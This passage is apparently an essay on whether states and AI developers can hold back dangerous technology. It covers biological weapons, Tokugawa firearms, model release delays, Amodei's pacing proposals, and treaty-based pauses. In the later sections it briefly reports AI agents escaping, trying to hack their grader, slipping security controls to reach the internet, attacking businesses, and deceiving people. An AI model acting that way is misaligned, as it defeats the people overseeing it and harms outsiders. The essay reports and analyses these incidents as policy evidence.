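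### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States held back on biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, after a review by his National Security Council, Richard Nixon announced that the country would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

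The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) introduces a case study that traces the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The United States had been criticised for using tear gas and herbicides in the Vietnam War, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah near a site where the army was testing nerve gas. Pressure also came from inside the government. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes a request for the review from Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird.

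Biological weapons were also awkward to use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind may carry them the wrong way, and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. Nixon said that the consequences of biological weapons might be uncontrollable. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he also said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack on the country with nuclear weapons. The United States did keep its chemical weapons, to deter others from using theirs, according to the summary of the order in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*.

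The biological weapons Nixon gave up may have had military value. In the 1960s the American military carried out large trials over the Pacific, which suggested that aircraft could spread an infectious agent over a very wide area. A general planning for a long war might well have wanted to keep such weapons. But the temptation to keep them was weaker than it had been with the hydrogen bomb, and Joy makes the decision sound harder than it probably was.

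The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Byron (2012), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes Nixon telling the Senate that the agreement would "enhance the security of the United States".

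### What the Soviet Union gained by cheating

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded the bioweapons programme it had started in the 1920s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government set up in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later wrote that more than 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its peak. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains.

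Western governments had suspicions about the Soviet programme but no proof of its scale. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

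Arab News' *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* argues that both sides cheated, because the CIA disobeyed Nixon's order and kept a secret cache of agents and toxins. The CIA did disobey, but its small cache is hardly comparable to factories that could produce anthrax by the ton.

It is difficult to find any harm to the United States from giving up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept developing them, although people who argue against restraint because of careless rivals would usually expect some. The Soviet Union won no concession with its biological weapons, and could not have openly threatened to use them without admitting that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. A secret weapon can help in a surprise attack, but the United States could have responded with thousands of nuclear warheads. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, *The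 Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), could establish little about how the Soviet military meant to use the weapons. The only known mass deaths from the programme after 1972 were of Soviet citizens.

However, the weapons were never tested in a major war. Alibek described plans to load smallpox and plague onto missiles aimed at American cities. Smallpox could have made a nuclear war even worse by spreading among the survivors, although it is hard to see how this would have left the Soviet Union better off. The United States was also running a risk it did not know about, and was lucky that Soviet accidents stayed local.

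Nixon's renunciation certainly failed to persuade the Soviet leadership to stop. It may not have been believed by anyone who mattered.

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had hidden their programme, and that he changed his mind only after visiting the abandoned American sites in 1991. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence reinforced this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American work on such weapons. Soviet biologists also wanted the programme because their field had fallen far behind under Stalin, and military money was a way to rebuild it.

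So the American decision probably had little effect on the Soviet choice in either direction. Soviet leaders might have expanded the programme faster if the United States had openly kept its own, but nobody has shown this. The American example had more effect on other countries, most of which joined the convention and kept to it.

The United States also kept the ability to reverse its decision. Its defensive laboratories continued to handle dangerous microbes, which preserved much of the expertise but also some of the danger. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, which led the National Security Archive (2001) to publish its documents on Nixon's decision. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory had sent the letters, though a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove it.

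### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" that Maas mentions in Verfassungsblog is famous mostly because of *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth.

Perrin's account begins in 1543, when Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades, he writes, Japan had more guns than any European country. Guns helped decide the wars that united the country. After 1600 the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required licences and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin argues that the Japanese chose to return to the sword, though he does not claim that they abolished guns. He says they did so because the large warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a samurai, and because swords were beautiful and had great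 symbolic value. He was writing with nuclear weapons in mind, and wanted to show that a people can give up a weapon they have already adopted.

Many historians of Japan, including David Howell in a 2009 article on the social life of firearms, reject the idea that Japan gave up guns. Villagers kept guns to protect their crops, lords had companies of gunners, and schools continued to teach gunnery. Warriors bought fewer new guns mainly because Japan had no major war for more than two centuries after the shogunate suppressed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638. The shoguns did restrict guns, but largely to keep them away from potential rebels, which is closer to a government disarming its opponents than to a society giving up a weapon.

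Howell describes a more convincing kind of restraint. Farmers who had guns at home seldom took them to protests against their lords, and the lords were usually reluctant to fire on the protesters. Both sides could have used guns and had some reason to. But they kept their guns and limited one use of them, as doctors do with thalidomide.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger squadron early the next year, and the shogunate signed a treaty. Japan had guns in 1853, but it lacked steamships, modern naval artillery and the industry to build them. Nobody in Japan had considered these and turned them down, so giving up the gun does not explain why the country was too weak to refuse Perry. China had never given up guns, and Britain still defeated it easily in the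 Opium War of 1839 to 1842.

Perry's arrival shows that a country can fall dangerously far behind if it has little contact with its rivals and no wars to reveal its weaknesses. Whether the country chose to fall behind matters less to this point. Japan then caught up quickly. Both sides in its civil war of 1868 had modern rifles, and it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. But it first had to accept humiliating treaties, which kept foreigners outside the authority of its courts until 1899 and denied it full control of its tariffs until 1911.

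### When a state can afford to hold back

The cases differ in how much the weapon could affect the outcome of a war, what other means the restrained state had to threaten its rivals, and how long that state would have needed to catch up.

| | Hydrogen bomb | Biological weapons | Guns in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How decisive | Much more destructive, but atomic bombs could already destroy cities | Possibly devastating, but slow and unpredictable | Decisive in the civil wars, much less useful in peacetime |
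| Other means of deterrence | A large atomic stockpile | Nuclear weapons | Distance and a large warrior class, which were not enough by 1853 |
| Time to catch up | Two to three years from the 1953 Soviet test, on York's estimate | Probably a few years, once it knew | About four decades to match a major power |

More's warning holds when the restrained side cannot catch up, or find another way to defend itself, before its rival can use the weapon. In York's worst case, the United States needs up to 32 months after the Soviet test of August 1953 to catch up. The Soviet Union needs 27 months to test a full hydrogen bomb and then several years to build many of them, so the United States has time to respond. The same refusal could have been disastrous if the United States had had no atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had been able to build a large arsenal in secret.

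York's reasoning depends on a state being able to see what its rival is doing. American aircraft had picked up traces of the first Soviet atomic test within days, and the commissioners expected to detect a hydrogen bomb as well. The United States remained ignorant of Soviet work on biological weapons for well over a decade, but its nuclear weapons protected it anyway. A state that holds back probably needs only one of these safeguards, detection or a nuclear deterrent, but it would be reckless to hold back with neither.

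These cases are little evidence that a weak state can safely hold back. In both American cases, the United States was the strongest country in the world when it held back or considered doing so. The people in Schmachtenberger's story about the plough had no stockpile of something else to fall back on, and nothing in the history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that they could safely have gone without ploughs.

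The cases also give little hope that a state can lead its rivals by example. The Soviet Union expanded its biological programme after the Americans had ended theirs, and Sakharov thought it would have taken advantage of an American refusal to build the hydrogen bomb. Someone who wants a state to hold back alone would do better to argue that it can do so without serious loss than to promise that its main rival will follow.

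How far these cases apply to AI depends partly on what AI turns out to do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect. A training run produces no fallout, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one serving customers from the outside. AI is closer to the Soviet biological programme than to the hydrogen bomb in how hard it is to detect.

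Hatz also reports Ord's finding that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Ord concludes that a leading AI project would have rivals close behind it, and he meant this as a warning to leaders who plan to leave safety work until the last moment. But it also suggests that a state that held back could catch up fairly quickly, as long as it had kept its researchers and computing power.

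That would be little help if Hunter Ash is right that a superintelligence would act as soon as someone built it, because there would be no delay like the years between a first weapons test and an arsenal. Hatz reviews some work on possible substitute deterrents, such as threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres. If AI's advantages instead arrive gradually, a state that waited six months would mostly lose business, and it could judge from its rivals' products how far behind it was.

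## AI developers that held back

AI companies risk losing business when they wait to release a model. Since 2019, several have held one back, and the details of each case help show whether the company was giving something up or just being careful with its business.

### GPT-2 and the unreleased chatbots

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It published a small version but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

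In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy and estimated that training one cost about $50,000. OpenAI and its research partners used the nine months to study misuse, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of it by the end of that period. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output.

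Withholding GPT-2 was restraint, since AI researchers normally published their models and gained credit for doing so. But OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it gave up little, and some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI also withheld GPT-3 in 2020 and again cited safety, but this time it charged people for access, so from then on withholding a model was also a way to make money from it.

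Google held back for longer. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the public couldn't use either one. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had refused to let two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, release their chatbot, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 to found their own chatbot company. Google also had a commercial reason to refuse, because it earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have drawn people away from search.

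OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because its reputation was at stake, CNBC reported. Google nevertheless announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. A factual error in Bard's first advertisement helped take about $100 billion off the value of Google's parent company in a day. Google had been right to fear embarrassment, but it went ahead once waiting looked like the greater commercial risk. It had held its chatbots back for about three years, then released one less than four months after a rival did, which looks much more like commercial caution than restraint.

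Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In the meantime, its researchers published a method for training a model to follow written principles. The company began to offer Claude to customers in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to release its chatbot before ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in two months.

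Outsiders could not see that Anthropic was holding back, which may have defeated part of the purpose of doing so. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Before 1950, Soviet leaders similarly mistook the low-priority American hydrogen bomb project for an intensive one.

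Anthropic lost first place, but by September 2026 it was winning the AI race, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Aschenbrenner had warned that a developer a few months behind might never catch up. His warning has therefore not held for chatbots, although it could still hold for systems that improve themselves.

### Promises with a way out

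Developers later wrote down the conditions under which they would hold back. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards its most dangerous models need. It may now adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

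In a stag hunt, it can make sense to cooperate only as long as others do. The public announcement is also valuable, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had lowered its standards. But the provision lets a careless rival influence the standards of a more careful company. Anthropic had a similar clause in its policy from October 2024, and gave the same excuse as Glover's bandits, who each take a single bean from every plate. It explained that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add only a little to it.

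In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and version 3 of the policy removed it. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that one company could hardly achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to act. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models.

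These are mostly arguments against dropping out of the race, and Anthropic did not rule out a delay. TIME reported that the company would still consider one if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on the risks.

Anthropic may have replaced a promise it could not keep with a more realistic one. But it removed the stricter promise as its models were approaching the point where that promise might have constrained it, and its own leaders now decide whether both conditions hold. The old promise turned out to be poor evidence of how the company would behave. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited this change when a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was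 not a safe AI company.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after changing its policy, Anthropic still withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered it to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. A week later, OpenAI offered its own specialised model to security teams it had vetted.

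In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder described as the first public model in the Mythos class. The general public had waited about two months. The delay was short but useful, because a repaired flaw stays repaired when attackers get a similar model. The biologists at Asilomar used their moratorium similarly, to plan bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

Anthropic lost some sales but gained publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. Some commentators suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, but that would not explain why it chose to serve organisations that could repair the software most people rely on.

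Mythos Preview also changed what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked of governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he mentioned Collingridge's dilemma and explained that the company had supported only transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers had arrived, and he now wanted regulators to test frontier models as they test aircraft and to block unsafe ones. He thought stricter measures should wait until AI looked less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon.

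### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

Three months later, in the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei wanted more than tests, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which he described as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

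Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. He argues that in 2023 models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so safety researchers had little to study. Researchers can now observe both dangerous behaviour and the effects of trying to correct it.

Amodei is probably right about research on the models themselves, but people could have used the time from a slower pace in other ways. In his June essay, he complained that governments' first steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. Slowing down from 2023 might have let them make up some of that year, and outside evaluators could have begun training people and agreeing on standards. He also says that pacing would give society more time to deliberate, and that benefit did not depend on better models.

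His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
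3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on it, because nobody can rely on a limit without knowing whether other companies are keeping to it. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's own reports, though hundreds of pages long, were not enough for this. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

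### How rivals and the White House responded

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). He also told employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Parekh adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, did not.

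Grech complained five days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since President Trump attacked it. Trump had called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that pacing would help China and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Musk's record gives some reason for doubt. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, then announced an AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were over.

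OpenAI's conduct gives its agreement more weight. It had delayed the launch of a model called Astra in early September to strengthen its safeguards. That month it also delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In mid-November it announced agreements with four outside assessors.

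OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then, Google and Anthropic had also released new models.

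OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, which it could have sold, at the risk of losing customers. But companies won't pay much for an agent that lies to them or enters other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked other businesses that summer. A careful manufacturer concerned only with its business would probably have made the same decision. The episode shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which is important, but it is weaker evidence that the company would give up a profitable model.

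On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1, Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the executives at the meeting included Amodei, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google and Meta.

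The accord's signatories promised four layers of protection for frontier models: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but it leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

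The accord could lead to restraint if an audit persuaded a board to withhold a model, but its terms don't include slowing down. It also depends on every company honoring it. Amodei wrote in November that a single defector could endanger the public even if most companies behaved safely, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Amodei's five principles

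Amodei therefore devoted much of his second essay, published on 30 November, to a law that would cover every frontier developer. He also listed what Anthropic was already doing, which matches fairly closely what the law would require.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishing risk reports |
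| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed bodies, with power to block releases and internal training | Pausing general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved |
| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's | Working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | A wait of 14 days |
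| Pacing the frontier | Thresholds that block more capable models unless safety and security have improved to match | Delaying its next model by at least six weeks |

A federal law like this may not come soon. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such law.

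The 14-day wait applies only to research that makes models more capable, so safety and security teams can use a new model at once. It probably delays Anthropic's capability research by less than two weeks, because the company can keep using its current model in the meantime. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose the current model doubles the speed of research and a new one would triple it. In 14 days, Anthropic would do work that would have taken a little over 9 days with the new model, so it would lose less than 5 days. On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the research by 20 to 30 days.

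The loss grows with the difference between the two models, so the rule slows self-improvement most when each new model is a big advance. But it delays research by at most 14 days per model. If AI became able to build its successor in a week, two weeks might not be long enough for people to understand what it had built. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

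Anthropic's delay to its next model is more significant. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

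Anthropic wants to use the delay to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models. These transfers may slow Anthropic even after the delay ends, because the staff will not automatically return to their old jobs in January.

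### Why he rejects a halt

Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are very large, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That condition is vague. Someone who wanted to hold the company to it would need to know which test results would change its leaders' minds.

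Amodei thinks that a careful company does more good by competing. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, then relies on rivals copying it to avoid losing staff or customers. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

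In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and so encourages others to run both races. This would do more harm than good if even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. He points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks the example has more force when it comes from the leader. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small.

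The events of 2026 offer evidence for both of them. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators hours after Anthropic did, as Amodei's theory predicts. But in the same year, AI began to accelerate its own development at several companies, including Anthropic. The day before Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models, as Constantin reported. Rivals seem more willing to copy a practice that lets them keep their speed, such as admitting evaluators, than one that slows them down.

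Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress. Both think states should be free to pass stricter rules for frontier AI than the federal government's, and that obeying those rules should not protect a company from lawsuits when it has been careless.

### Telling restraint from commercial caution

A company that delays a product because it expects to lose money by launching it is not showing restraint. Anthropic's delay came 11 days after its shares began trading, and investors hardly seemed to mind. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A week earlier, they had fallen below their initial offering price.

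The rise suggests that investors expected the delay to cost little, or to improve the company's reputation enough to make up for the cost. But the rise may have had other causes. Share prices were moving a lot in that period anyway, and some investors might have bought shares only because they believed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours, some experts thought them overblown, and Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay.

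Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, had resigned over safety a few days before the September essay, and more than 100 people protested against self-improving AI outside the company's headquarters on the day the shares began trading. A company that depends on a few thousand very skilled people may have to slow down to keep them. Critics also suspect that calls for pacing protect the leading firms. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, but it does mean his essays can't settle the question. Even self-interested restraint counts as restraint if the company gives up something it wanted.

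A precaution is better evidence of restraint when it mainly protects people other than the developer and its customers. When Anthropic guards its models against theft, it protects the public but also its own most valuable asset. When it holds back a release because its filters might not stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon, it mainly protects people who will never be its customers. Its pause on general releases is therefore better evidence than its 18,000 security repairs. By the same standard, OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 would be more impressive if the model had pleased its users and endangered only other people.

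What a company does internally with a model it withholds from the public also matters. If it uses the model to develop the next one, it loses some sales but doesn't slow its own work. Outsiders can't easily see this advantage, so a company interested only in its reputation would have little reason to give it up. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives up a small part of it, and the company has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. METR's staff can check whether Anthropic keeps to such limits, if it lets them publish what they find.

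Before testing a model, developers could publish the results it must achieve to be released, and then report every failure. This would make their decisions easier to judge. After ten or twenty models, anyone could see whether a company had released some that failed, and whether it did so mainly when a rival had just launched something better. Google's record with chatbots is a warning, because Google delayed the longest of any company in this history but also had the strongest commercial reason to wait, and it ended the delay soon after that reason disappeared.

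Anthropic will face a similar test in January 2027. It has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Google or OpenAI has released a clearly better model by then, and METR reports that Anthropic's safety work is unfinished, a longer delay would be hard to explain as good business. Anthropic would be doing what Google did in 2023 if it began training on schedule anyway.

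## Whether rivals can hold back together

If holding back alone is dangerous, rivals can try to do it together. Two well-known successes are the 1963 treaty that ended most nuclear tests above ground and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country gave up the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Harris cites both as precedents for AI.

### The partial test ban

In the 1950s nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists later found some of it in children's milk teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending all tests in 1958, and stopped testing while they talked. No treaty required them to keep the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb in history.

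Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over underground tests. Aircraft could pick up debris from an explosion in the air, as they had after the first Soviet test in 1949, but seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and suspected that inspectors would spy. In July the negotiators left underground tests out and finished in less than two weeks. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other with its own instruments.

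The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Underground testing, which the treaty allowed, was a good substitute for the tests it banned, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. President Kennedy also promised his generals that the United States would stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. Any member can leave the treaty at three months' notice. France and China did not sign, and they continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

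The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of new weapons. Its negotiators succeeded by banning only what they could check. A similar approach to AI might limit public releases, which anyone can observe, while companies kept using more dangerous models internally.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were useful gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them almost entirely by 1996.

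Governments report how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals their companies make and trade, and scientists can check the totals because the gases stay in the air for decades. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. But the discovery took about six years, and a pause on AI probably could not survive that long a delay, even though the ozone layer could.

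The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's cuts to CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected benefits of more than a trillion dollars even if the United States acted alone, so the country had reason to cut CFCs whatever others did. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer members ten more years to comply and, later, money to help them switch.

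The first version of the Montreal Protocol did not cover some CFC substitutes that turned out to damage the ozone layer or warm the climate, and it did not require anyone to collect the CFCs in old refrigerators. But members could tighten the limits as they learned more, and they did so repeatedly.

Frontier AI has no comparable substitute. The closest may be the models people already have, and a pause would mean giving up less if everyone could keep using them.

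### How long a pause could last

The economist Li Gan worked out what would make a pause between two AI powers hold in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), and offers the result as a test for proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause.

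The model begins with a leader that stops alone while its follower is six months behind. About 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

If the follower's own research is steady, the catch-up time is the lead in months multiplied by (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. When *u* is 3.9, copying supplies about 80 percent of progress, and the catch-up time for a six-month lead is 12 months. Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from copying. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the share that would fit them. For the same 12 months, copying would have to supply 94 percent of progress if the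 lead were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight.

A leader can also make things worse by slowing down in the wrong way. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader makes its researchers use an older model, a rule much like Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement, the risk from its own development falls from 75 percent to 68 percent, but the total risk rises to 87 percent. This is because the rule slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up.

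If both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the risk falls to 27 percent. The leader can do almost as well by pausing alone, at 29 percent, but it cannot pause any longer without letting the follower overtake it. Together they can pause for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7 percent. This assumes that all danger ends once one country completes its development safely. If the other country's work stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

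Both countries would gain from a pause, but each would gain more by secretly breaking it. The model deals with this in four steps:

1. Each country values a shared pause at 2.5, a race at 1, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and falling victim to one at 0.6.
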